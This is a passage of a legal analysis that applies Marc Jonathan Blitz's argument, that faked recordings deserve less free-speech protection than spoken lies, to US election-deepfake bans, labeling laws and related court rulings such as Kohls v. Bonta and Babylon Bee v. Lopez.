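# Marc Jonathan Blitz's free-speech test applied to US laws on election and intimate deepfakes

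## Blitz's argument and the questions it asks of a deepfake law

A deepfake is realistic video, audio or imagery, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows something that did not happen. Some US laws ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates before an election, some allow a deepfake to circulate if it carries a label, and some punish people who make or share synthetic sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. These laws restrict what people may create and post, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. To judge whether a deepfake law is valid, a court must decide whether the First Amendment applies to the conduct at all (coverage) and, if it does, how strongly it shields that conduct (protection).

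Marc Jonathan Blitz, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, argues in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020) that a deepfake passed off as real footage is closer to fabricated evidence than to a lie, and that people who fabricate evidence have a weaker claim to free speech than people who lie. Only a few deepfake laws existed when he wrote, including early election bans in California and Texas, so any application of his argument to later statutes is an inference.

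### Alvarez and the case for protecting deepfakes

Blitz's argument begins with *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Xavier Alvarez had claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest American award for bravery in battle, though he had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a federal crime to falsely claim a military decoration. Six of the nine justices found the law unconstitutional but disagreed on why.

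As Blitz reads the opinions, Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, held that government may not punish a statement merely because it is false. A lie loses its protection when it causes a "legally cognizable harm", meaning harm of a kind the law has long punished, such as fraud or defamation. Any other restriction on lying must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The law must serve a compelling interest and use the means that restrict speech least. Justice Breyer, writing for two justices, preferred intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. He kept strict scrutiny for laws against false statements about subjects like history, religion and the social sciences. Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that false factual statements have no First Amendment value in themselves,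 and that courts protect some of them only to avoid deterring true speech. Even he would not have let government police lies about history or science, because he doubted that officials could do so without targeting views they disliked.

Legal scholars writing about deepfakes have often reasoned directly from this case. People post video on social media much as they post comments, and courts already treat films, video games and recordings as expression. If Alvarez had a right to state a falsehood in words, it seems to follow that he had a right to state the same falsehood in a video. On this view, a deepfake is a visual lie, and government may punish it only if it defrauds or defames someone, or in the rare case where the punishment meets strict scrutiny, perhaps for a fake video of a missile attack that starts a panic.

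Blitz lays out this view at length in order to reject it, but some writers have quoted his summary as his own position. For example, Munshi (2025) attributes to him the claim that deepfakes are "presumptively protected" under *Alvarez* in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a post for a University of North Carolina law journal.

### Why he does not rest the case on harm

Blitz accepts the part of *Alvarez* that lets government punish harmful lies. A caller who clones a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandmother commits fraud. Someone who fakes a video of a businessman meeting a foreign agent can be liable for defamation, and someone who uses a deepfake to pose as a government official commits impersonation. State laws against false personation, such as Oklahoma's, apply to a person who signs a document or gains a benefit while posing as somebody else. Blitz does not expect the First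 Amendment to protect any of these acts.

Fakes that hurt nobody in particular are the difficult case. A video of a man shaking hands with a president he never met, for example, does not damage anyone's finances or reputation. But once the public knows how easily anyone can make such a video, people will start to doubt genuine recordings, and wrongdoers can dismiss real footage as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". No single deepfake creates it, and Kennedy's and Breyer's opinions provide little basis for addressing it.

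One solution would be to count lost trust in video as a legally cognizable harm. Kennedy came close to this when he accepted laws against impersonating officials even where nobody loses money, reasoning that impersonators damage trust in government. Blitz rejects this solution because nearly every lie that someone believes does some damage, a point he draws from the legal scholars Alan Chen and Justin Marceau. Spoken lies erode trust in speech just as fake videos erode trust in video. If lost trust were enough, the government could punish almost any lie, leaving little protection under *Alvarez*.

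The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would accept much of that result. She argues that deliberate lies have no free-speech value, though she would still have courts review laws against them in case officials abuse the power. Blitz wants to keep applying *Alvarez* to words and use something like Shiffrin's approach for faked evidence. He therefore needs a way to distinguish words from faked evidence that does not depend on how much harm each does.

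### From forged news to faked evidence

Blitz had made a first attempt two years earlier in *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (2018), which dealt with forgery, such as a false story disguised as a *Washington Post* article. Such a story is false about its source as well as its content. He proposed an "addendum" to *Alvarez* that would give government more power over falsehoods with faked marks of reliability, such as a newspaper's appearance or a video recording, than over false words alone. Government would not always have to prove some further harm.

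The proposal was tentative. Government would still have to leave the content of public debate alone, so courts would have to separate a message from its medium, which Blitz admitted could be hard. A fake newspaper's design may fool people even if it copies no real paper's trademark, yet that design seems as expressive as a book cover. He also warned that filmmakers use the same software that forges news, and that no law can make people trust reporters over conspiracy theorists. In the 2018 essay, he still described forgery as a distinctive type of harm. By 2020, his argument relied less on harm and mostly on coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies at all.

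To show why, Blitz varies the facts of *Alvarez*. In the real case, Alvarez told people that he had the medal, and they had only his word for it. In one variation, Alvarez builds a website that looks like an official register of medal winners and lists himself among the genuine ones. In another, he makes a video in which President Reagan describes his courage and puts the medal around his neck, then splices it among real clips of Reagan honoring other people. A viewer who recognizes those people may well conclude that the whole film is authentic.

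Much of Blitz's argument depends on the register. Kennedy and Breyer both thought the country could tolerate lies like Alvarez's partly because government could publish a register of the true winners, and anyone could check a boast against it. That reasoning fails if the liar also has a right to forge the register. Neither opinion discusses forgery of this kind, but both accept laws against impersonating the government, and the dissenters would have let government punish even the spoken lie. Blitz infers that all nine justices would have let government punish the forgery, and the inference seems sound.

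The argument is harder to extend from the fake register to the fake ceremony video, because the register trades on the government's authority, which the government has an obvious claim to defend, while the video relies only on viewers' trust in cameras. Blitz answers that both deceptions work in the same way. In each, a person presents his own story, which listeners would otherwise know to treat with caution, as the kind of record people use to check stories.

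### What viewers think they are looking at

Blitz extends his argument with three analogies, the first of which compares some deepfakes to a counterfeit environment. In a 2002 prank for an MTV show, a couple walked into their Las Vegas hotel room and found what looked like a corpse in a pool of blood, and security guards began to question them. Blitz thinks the broadcast might be speech but doubts that the prank was, because it depended on the couple believing the body was real, not on their seeing it as anyone's message. He argues that the First Amendment likewise doesn't cover a doctored security-camera feed or a video call in which a stranger uses a friend's face and voice.

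Deepfakes made as creative fiction are at the other extreme. The film *Forrest Gump* (1994) shows President Johnson giving a Medal of Honor to its invented hero, and viewers know the scene is made up. Such fiction is fully protected, whether it comes from a studio or from an amateur who posts a fantasy on YouTube.

False testimony, in which someone posts a deepfake and presents it as real, falls between these two cases. Viewers know that a person posted the clip, as they would with a story, but they believe the events in it happened. The *Alvarez*-based view treats this case like a spoken lie, while Blitz places it closer to the example of the corpse in the hotel room.

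He bases this on a distinction from the philosophy of knowledge. A belief is testimonial when someone holds it because another person said so, and non-testimonial when it rests on something else, such as eyesight, a thermometer or a GPS reading. If friends boast that they were at the last game of the 2016 World Series, anyone who believes them is relying on their word. But if they produce a time-stamped video of themselves in the stands, the viewer thinks she can see for herself. Blitz calls a deception a non-testimonial falsehood when it works through faked evidence that people believe they can check.

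Courts rely on the distinction elsewhere in constitutional law. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not compel a defendant to testify against herself, but it may take her blood. Blitz acknowledges that courts have not used the distinction in free-speech cases, where they ask instead whether conduct is expressive. He therefore gives two reasons why it should matter there.

One part of Blitz's argument concerns the speaker. Courts may have to tolerate lies because a government that could police them would have too much control over how people describe themselves. But a person's control over her own words does not extend to every source others might use to learn about her. Someone who falsely says she received a Purple Heart has no comparable right to alter the army's records or the footage of the ceremony.

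The other concerns the audience. People know that strangers lie, and under the law each listener is supposed to be, in Justice Jackson's phrase, a "watchman for truth". Listeners can do that only if they have evidence more reliable than what people tell them. The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because people can use them to settle disputes between witnesses, and are less likely to lie when they know recordings exist. Blitz also draws on the legal scholar Robert Post, who observes that the First Amendment does not protect a faulty navigation chart, because readers rely on charts rather than argue with them. A person may have the right to share an accurate chart or real camera footage without having the right to falsify it.

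### The skeptical viewer

This argument assumes that people reasonably trust video. The most serious objection is that they should stop trusting it. People have learned that photographs can be faked, and a representative of Lyrebird, a company that cloned voices, predicted that they would come to treat audio recordings the same way. On this view, a deepfake betrays no reasonable trust, because viewers who know about the technology should doubt a clip as they would a stranger's word.

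Blitz concedes that nobody yet knew how viewers would adapt, and that film audiences cope well with realistic special effects. He also accepts that one could plausibly say viewers are not justified in treating a clip on YouTube or Twitter as a camera's record. That objection has grown stronger since he wrote. Munshi reports that Sora 2, an OpenAI app that turns a typed description into realistic video, reached a million downloads less than five days after its release.

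The reply comes from the law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that when a new technology upsets the balance between privacy and policing, the Supreme Court changes the rules to restore it. He calls this "equilibrium adjustment". In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had used a thermal imager to learn what was happening inside a house without entering it. The Court held the technology to the old limits rather than expecting residents to hide better. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, although police could already search a wallet or a cigarette box without one. The adjustment can also favor the state. In *California v. Ciraolo*, the Court let police look down from an airplane at marijuana plants that a man had surrounded with a high fence.

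Blitz wants courts to treat deepfakes the same way. Technology now gives speakers control over records they could not control before, but he sees no reason to expand their constitutional rights to match. He finds a free-speech precedent in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned computer code for unlocking DVDs. The appeals court treated the code as speech when programmers read it and as a tool when a computer ran it, and allowed the government to restrict it as a tool. Blitz also does not think detection software fully solves the problem. If viewers must investigate each clip before believing it, they still cannot rely on recordings as they once did, and forgers may learn to evade the detectors.

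This reply concerns what the law ought to preserve, so evidence that viewers have become warier does not refute it. But it still depends on facts about what people believe. The Court could defend the privacy of the home because people still regard homes as private. If people lose the habit of trusting video, it becomes less clear what balance there is to restore. *Kyllo* and *Riley* are also awkward models because they limited government, whereas Blitz would give government more power over something that often is expression. *Ciraolo* and *Corley* fit his proposal better.

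### A test case in the appeals courts

Two federal appeals courts have considered a question close to Blitz's. The Stolen Valor Act dealt with spoken claims, but federal law also once made it a crime to wear an unearned medal. The Fourth Circuit upheld that ban in *United States v. Hamilton* (2012). It reasoned that true speech may correct a false statement that people hear, but that "speech may not effectively counter that which a person sees". The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Swisher* (2016), holding that a man who wears a medal sends a message about the respect he deserves, and that *Alvarez* protects the message even when it is false.

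Blitz sides with the Fourth Circuit. He points out that the Supreme Court called a ban on forging draft cards clearly valid in *United States v. O'Brien*, its 1968 decision on burning them, and that a medal serves as evidence about its wearer much as a draft card does. He also notes that making a Medal of Honor without authorization is still a crime. Courts generally protect the steps needed to produce speech, so if wearing a false medal were protected speech, making one should have some protection too.

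The split both supports and weakens his theory. The judges in *Hamilton* found the difference between hearing and seeing important enough to decide the case, while those in *Swisher* treated the same kind of deception as just another lie. Blitz himself allows that wearing an unearned medal is not quite the same as forging one. A deepfake is a forgery, which helps his argument, but it is also a video, and a video is much easier to regard as a medium of expression than a medal is.

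### The test in five questions

In Part VI of the 2020 article, Blitz proposes a milder doctrine than his theory might suggest. A fake that only deceives, such as doctored security footage, may fall outside the First Amendment except for the rule of viewpoint neutrality, which bars a law from favoring or punishing speech for the opinion it supports. But many of the deepfakes that worry legislators appear on social media, among jokes, art and political argument. He places these on a "middle ground" and applies intermediate scrutiny, as courts do when someone burns a draft card in protest and the government wants to protect the card without silencing the protest. Unlike Breyer, he would not apply strict scrutiny merely because the fake concerns a matter of public interest.

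Blitz gives no checklist. The following sequence is a reconstruction of Part VI, with the exceptions from *Alvarez* placed first.

1. Does the fake cause a harm the law already punishes? If it defrauds, defames or unlawfully impersonates someone, government can act under *Alvarez* as it stands, and the rest of the theory is not needed.

2. Do viewers take it for a camera's record, or for someone's art or claim? Open fiction keeps full protection, and so does a video that viewers understand as an illustration of the speaker's own argument. The case for regulation begins when people believe they are seeing what a camera saw.

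3. Is the law viewpoint-neutral? A statute that reached only fakes favoring one side would face strict scrutiny. Blitz thinks neutrality is easier to maintain here than with spoken lies, because people who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a video is synthetic, much as they might agree that a Picasso is forged.

4. Is the deception mixed with art or politics, so that intermediate scrutiny applies? Blitz expects government to show an important interest without much trouble, since preventing deception and preserving trust in recordings would both usually count. The outcome will then tend to depend on how much legitimate expression the law sweeps in.

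5. Would a label or viewers' own means of detection do instead of a ban? Blitz prefers labels to bans, and even a labeling rule might fail if viewers could fairly easily spot the fakes for themselves.

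## Laws that ban deceptive election deepfakes

Blitz cites two bans on election deepfakes. Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the person intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. California barred people from distributing deceptive recordings of a candidate with "actual malice", a term from defamation law that roughly means knowing something is false or not caring whether it is. The recording had to look authentic and change how its audience understood the candidate. Blitz cautiously suggests that disclosure rules for election videos, and perhaps even prohibitions, might survive under his approach.

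More than two dozen states now regulate election deepfakes, some with bans and others with labeling rules. Congress has not set a national standard, and in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka sees no consensus among the state laws.

The bans share a basic design. Most apply only near an election, though Hawaii's ran from February of each even-numbered year until the general election in November. They require a guilty state of mind, such as intent to influence the result or recklessness about the effect on voters. They define a deceptive fake by what a reasonable viewer would believe, and they often exempt broadcasters, online platforms and labeled fakes. They differ most in who may sue. Some leave enforcement largely to officials and the person depicted, while California let anyone who had received the fake sue.

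### California's AB 2839

California passed that broader law, AB 2839, in 2024. It covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for "an authentic record" of what it showed. The law banned distributing such media if it falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the outcome. A recipient could seek damages even from someone who only reposted the fake.

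Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", challenged California's AB 2839 over a mock campaign ad that used an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert joined him. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge Mendez (2025) ruled for all three and permanently barred California from enforcing the law against them.

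Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, because it applied only to false material on certain topics, such as candidates and ballots. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and by speaker, because candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air labeled fakes, while other people faced stricter rules. Under current doctrine, a content-based restriction on political speech is enough to trigger strict scrutiny, and California agreed that this standard applied.

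The state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and Mendez accepted evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them from voting. But California had not shown that milder measures would fail. It already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. It could have limited AB 2839 to lies that interfere with voting or to false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only harmed candidates to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking. The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to answer, but the plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced notes already in use on social media.

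California's main defense, which was close to Blitz's theory, was that AB 2839 covered only media that purported to be a record of real events, and so did not cover obvious parody. Mendez rejected this argument because people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings, and California had earlier conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video. When he asked at oral argument whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position, which helped persuade him that the law was also too vague.

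California also argued that falsehoods meant to manipulate voters cause a harm the law recognizes. Mendez answered that *Alvarez* protects even deliberate lies, and that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer an injury. He did not consider whether a faked recording is different in kind from a lie. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an outside group supporting the state, came closest to raising that question when it compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials, but it conceded that AB 2839 was broader.

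Mendez's closing remarks are nevertheless hard to reconcile with Blitz's argument. He wrote that new media have the same protection as old ones and that free-speech principles "do not waver when technological changes occur". He then quoted the passage about each person being a "watchman for truth". Blitz uses that passage to argue that listeners need authentic records, but Mendez took it to mean that government should not decide for voters which recordings to believe.

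### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and an offense meant to cause violence was a felony. The depicted person could sue, as could organizations representing voters likely to be deceived. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, one showing Donald Trump endorsing him and another showing Green holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled".

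On January 30, 2026, days before the law's election-year restrictions were due to resume, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the state from enforcing it. Her ruling in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026) largely follows *Kohls v. Bonta*. Park applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech based on its content and speaker. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the state had less restrictive options.

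She also found the law far too broad. It covered media made with any "digital technology", a term it left undefined, so even a minor edit to a photograph might count. The state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw. The law did not require proof that a fake had harmed anyone, and officials would have had to judge the risk for themselves.

The experts in the case disagreed about whether deepfakes are special. Hawaii's expert described them as realistic, hard to forget and quick to spread. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation has the same features. That reply is a good answer to the argument that deepfakes deserve less protection because they do more damage, but it does not address Blitz's distinction, which does not rest on harm.

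Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, defends the ruling and argues for strong protection. Americans have long used exaggerated pictures to attack politicians, and in 1988 the Supreme Court protected a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. A law that threatens satirists with prosecution would suppress some of this tradition. Calvert argues that the better remedy is counterspeech, or more speech that exposes the falsehood. The state could correct fakes itself, keep a public database of them and teach voters how to spot them.

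The point about satire is strong, and Blitz would accept much of it, since he gives open fiction full protection. The argument for counterspeech is weaker against realistic fakes. The database resembles the register of medal winners that Justices Kennedy and Breyer had in mind in *Alvarez*, but it can list only the fakes someone has already caught, whereas the register can list every real winner. A candidate who denies having said something on video also asks voters to believe her over what seems to be a recording. She may persuade them, particularly if she has her own footage, but denying a video convincingly is harder than denying a rumor.

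### Minnesota's law remains in force

Minnesota bans sharing deepfakes within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election. The statute covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe they show real speech or conduct. The ban applies only if the person sharing the deepfake intends to injure a candidate or influence the election result.

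Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared his Harris video. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused to block the law while the case went on. The Eighth Circuit affirmed that decision in *Kohls v. Ellison*, in an opinion by Colloton (2026), without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which suggested that she did not urgently need one.

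The court's treatment of the Harris video is more useful for Blitz's theory than the result. The judges held that Kohls could not sue because the law did not cover his version, whose title marked it as a parody. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they held that Franson could sue because she had shared the same video without a label, and a reasonable person could have taken it for real. The judges thus considered how viewers would encounter the video as well as what was in it. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the title does not appear in the video itself. Their objection has some force, since people can easily repost a clip without its title.

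X Corp., which owns the social network X, has separately challenged Minnesota's law. In December 2025, a judge dismissed the company's claim that a federal statute on internet platforms overrides the law, but MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that she did not address its First Amendment claim. The company amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

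Another case suggests that the Eighth Circuit may not be lenient. In August 2026, Stras (2026), writing for a different panel in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, rejected the idea that Minnesota could criminalize a group's claim that certain felons cannot vote. But that claim was made in words, so Blitz could agree with the result and still defend a ban on faked recordings.

### The bans under Blitz's questions

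Harm alone cannot justify everything these bans cover. Each covers some fakes that amount to defamation or fraud, but none requires actual harm. California's law required only that harm be likely, and Hawaii's only that someone disregard a risk of harm. Texas and Minnesota require bad intent but no injury. To defend banning the other fakes these laws cover, a state would need Blitz's argument that faked evidence deserves less free-speech protection.

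AB 2839's test for what viewers would believe matches Blitz's theory best. Its phrase "authentic record" describes almost exactly the kind of deception he has in mind. Hawaii's definition is looser because it requires only that a reasonable viewer would believe the event took place. Suppose a campaign releases an obvious cartoon of a candidate taking a bribe and insists that this is what happened. Voters may believe the campaign, but they would be relying on its word, not on what they take to be footage. Hawaii's law might cover the cartoon, while Blitz would treat it like a spoken lie. Minnesota's law mostly avoids this problem by requiring that the fake itself be realistic.

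AB 2839 was not neutral, even though it protected Democrats and Republicans alike. In any single race, it banned a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but allowed one of the same candidate rescuing a child. Blitz's reasons for regulating deepfakes cannot justify that difference, because both videos deceive voters about what a camera recorded and make real recordings harder to trust. The law would therefore fail his test too, but for a different reason than Mendez gave. For Mendez, the law's focus on certain topics was enough to require strict scrutiny. Blitz could accept a law limited to elections, and would apply strict scrutiny only because this one treated praise and criticism differently.

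Montana's law has the same defect. It required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. In September 2026, a federal judge found the law viewpoint-based and blocked the state from enforcing it against the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

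Hawaii's Act 191 is harder to classify. As written, it covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, since either could change how people vote. Park thought it would probably discriminate in practice, because no candidate will sue over a fake that improves her own chances. But her opponent might, since the act allowed suits by any candidate whom a fake was likely to injure, and a fake that flatters one candidate can injure another. Uneven enforcement is a real danger, but it seems a weaker reason to find that the law fails Blitz's test than the one-sided wording of AB 2839. The Texas and Minnesota laws, as worded, also pass, because a person can intend to influence an election with a flattering fake.

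A neutral law would still have to meet intermediate scrutiny when it reaches political expression. Hawaii's Act 191 would probably fail that test too, because it leaves terms undefined and reaches private messages. Minnesota's law has a better chance, especially if its courts exclude videos that viewers would recognize as parody, but it still covers much political argument. Texas's law applies for the shortest period before an election and covers only video. All of these states would also have to explain why a label would not be enough. Hawaii let people avoid its ban by adding a label, which Blitz would count in the law's favor as long as the required label did not overwhelm the message.

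Even a well-drafted statute would face another obstacle in California and Hawaii, where federal trial judges must follow *Swisher*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit treated a false medal like a false claim. Neither Mendez nor Park cited *Swisher*, but a state relying on Blitz's distinction would have to persuade a judge that a fake video differs from a false medal, or ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where *Swisher* is not binding.

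### What a neutral ban would have to say

A version that fits Blitz's theory might read as follows:

"During the 60 days before an election, no one may knowingly distribute a fabricated recording of a candidate or election official in order to make people believe it is genuine, if a reasonable viewer or listener would take it for real. This applies whether the recording helps or hurts the person it shows. It does not apply to parody, fiction or illustration that people would recognize as such in context, or to a recording with a clear notice that it is synthetic. Only prosecutors, the person depicted and candidates in the same race may sue."

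This wording removes the question of whether a fake harms a candidate, which Mendez found hopelessly vague. He imagined an AI-generated video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might win over some voters and repel others. O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing Green raises the same difficulty, since it seems favorable to Green but comes from one of Green's critics. Under the neutral wording, a court would ask only whether the recording was fabricated and whether people were meant to believe it.

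The drawback is that the law would also cover fakes people make to help their own side, such as an unlabeled video that gives a candidate a larger crowd than she had. It would also still be a content-based law about elections, so a court that followed *Kohls v. Bonta* would apply strict scrutiny. Neutral wording helps only if the court accepts that faked recordings deserve less protection than lies.

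### Three fakes compared

The protection Blitz's test gives the Harris parody can depend on how the video is presented. Kohls posted it under a title that identified it as parody, so Blitz would fully protect it as open satire. Franson's unlabeled copy is a harder case. If viewers took the voice for Harris's own, the video could count as faked evidence, but it would still be political commentary, so intermediate scrutiny would apply. A ban that punished Franson for leaving out a title many viewers did not need would probably restrict too much speech.

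The Biden robocall is a much easier case. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. Listeners had no reason to think the call was satire, and it was useful to its maker only if they believed the voice was Biden's. It resembles the video call with a stolen face that Blitz places outside the First Amendment's protection, and also comes close to ordinary impersonation. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

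That acquittal complicates the claim that existing laws are sufficient, though it is only one verdict in unusual circumstances. Kramer argued in his defense that the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize the primary, so there was no real election to suppress. The narrower laws that Mendez suggested might have covered the call if prosecutors could show that it kept people from voting. A law limited to false dates and polling places might not have covered it, because the caller did not give the wrong date.

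Blitz imagines a deepfake that shows a candidate speaking words he had only written. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a similar ad in October 2025. In it, an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says "every day gets better for us", a remark about the government shutdown that the real Schumer had made to a reporter. The quotation was accurate, but the footage gave viewers a false picture of how he looked and sounded when he said it.

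Hawaii's definition might not have covered the ad, since Schumer did say the words. On Blitz's theory, the ad could still mislead viewers, because people watch a recording partly to judge the speaker's manner, which a forger also controls. But the committee included a small on-screen notice that the footage was AI-generated. If viewers noticed it, they had reason to treat the scene as the committee's illustration of a quotation, and the case for banning the ad would be weak.

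## Laws that require deepfakes to be labeled

Blitz expects more labeling laws than bans to survive, mainly because a notice like the one on the Schumer ad burdens a speaker much less than a ban does. In his account, viewers used to be able to tell invented scenes from recorded ones, and deepfakes have made that harder. A label lets viewers tell them apart again without removing the video.

Blitz cautions that even a labeling mandate might fail intermediate scrutiny if viewers can spot fakes well enough on their own or with help from social media companies.

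### Agreeing on what is fake

Labeling laws also require less judgment from the officials who enforce them. Blitz thinks people with opposed politics can agree on whether a video is synthetic, even if they could never agree on how much the economy improved under Obama or Trump.

Edited footage is a harder case. If someone cuts a politician's speech to two minutes, the politician's supporters may call the result misleading, while the editor says busy viewers wanted a short version. The election-law scholar Richard Hasen, whom Blitz cites, would require only a statement that the video had been altered, so nobody would have to decide why the editor cut the speech or whether the cut distorted it.

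Officials can enforce a labeling law without deciding what a video means only if the law covers every altered video. Such a law would put labels even on color corrections and trimmed pauses, and viewers would soon ignore the labels. If legislators exempt minor edits that leave the meaning intact, officials must again judge meaning. Blitz's claim is therefore most convincing for wholly synthetic scenes and cloned voices.

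Officials could also enforce a neutral rule only against their opponents. Blitz answers that they could do the same with a law against blocking traffic, and that courts usually wait for evidence of such abuse before taking away officials' power to enforce a rule.

### The right not to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A required label puts the government's words into someone else's video, which changes the message and may discourage people from making the video.

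The Supreme Court gives government more room to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it held that government may require commercial speakers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Hasen would apply this rule to large websites and social media platforms by requiring them to label altered videos as "altered". The label is factual and helps prevent deception. A user's video may be political, but Hasen argues that the platform hosts it as part of a business.

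Blitz doubts that this is enough to make the label a commercial disclosure. Commercial speech usually proposes a sale or advertises a product, and a fake video of a missile attack does neither. He imagines that after the government lost *Alvarez*, Congress orders platforms to check every claim to a military award against a government database. If the speaker's name is missing, the platform must mark the claim "inconsistent with government records". Courts would probably not apply *Zauderer* here, he argues, because a boast about a medal is no more commercial on Facebook than it was when Alvarez made it in person. A rule requiring platforms to label deepfakes has the same problem if the law treats a deepfake as just another lie.

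Blitz avoids this problem by treating the deepfake as a forged record. He compares the deepfake to the physical side of a protest, such as blocking an intersection, which the government may regulate as long as it does not regulate the protesters' message.

The medal example answers Hasen well, but it also shows how much Blitz's case for labels depends on his larger theory. A judge who rejects his distinction between lies and faked evidence will probably treat a label on a political video as compelled political speech and apply strict scrutiny, as happened in California.

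### California's label for parody

AB 2839, California's ban on deceptive election media, exempted satire and parody only if they carried a disclaimer saying that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen the whole time, in type at least as large as any other text. A disclaimer that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's parody of a Harris campaign ad.

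The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) temporarily blocked most of the law, including this label. Judge Mendez found that the disclaimer would drown out the joke and would fail even under a milder standard than strict scrutiny. But he thought a narrower label might pass, and he left in force a requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes, which he considered reasonable on its face. Neither side had specifically raised this provision.

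Mendez was less receptive to the parody label in his final ruling of August 2025, writing that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California compared the label to the disclosures required of campaign donors and advertisers, which courts often review more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists do creative work, and held that strict scrutiny applies whenever government compels noncommercial speech, even if it compels only a statement of fact. He also noted that the Ninth Circuit had rejected a San Francisco rule requiring a label that took up just 20 percent of an advertisement.

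Mendez also struck down the audio rule. It was part of a provision about candidates who post fakes of themselves, so it singled out one group of speakers. California offered to give up the type-size requirement to save the parody label, but with the ban gone, the state would then have required labels on parody but not on deceptive fakes. Mendez objected that California had not required labels on deceptive media in general. A general rule would meet that objection, but under his reasoning it would still face strict scrutiny.

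Blitz's theory supports much of this result. A label that covers the whole picture restricts far more speech than necessary, and the case for labels is strongest for fakes meant to pass as real footage, not for open parody. He would disagree with Mendez about a modest notice on a realistic fake, to which he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

Blitz also takes seriously the worry that a label can ruin a joke, because some art depends on deceiving people. He thinks government should usually stay out if the audience has agreed to be fooled, as in a museum exhibit or a virtual reality game. Unannounced deception, which Sacha Baron Cohen has used in comedy to criticize people's political views, is a harder case. Blitz suggests that government may have little interest in regulating a brief deception that the artist corrects before anyone relies on it. A labeling law could follow this suggestion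 by letting satirists reveal the fake at the end of a video. That would preserve the joke, but it would not help people who see only a clip that someone else has cut from the middle.

### Putting the duty on platforms

California's AB 2655, passed in the same year, required large online platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. As X Corp. (2026) describes it in its appeal brief, the law covered platforms with at least a million California users. They had to remove certain fakes that users reported during the 120 days before an election. The labeling requirement began six months before the election and also covered some fakes in election advertising. Platforms had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to act on it. If they did not comply, government lawyers could sue, and so could candidates and officials who had reported the fakes.

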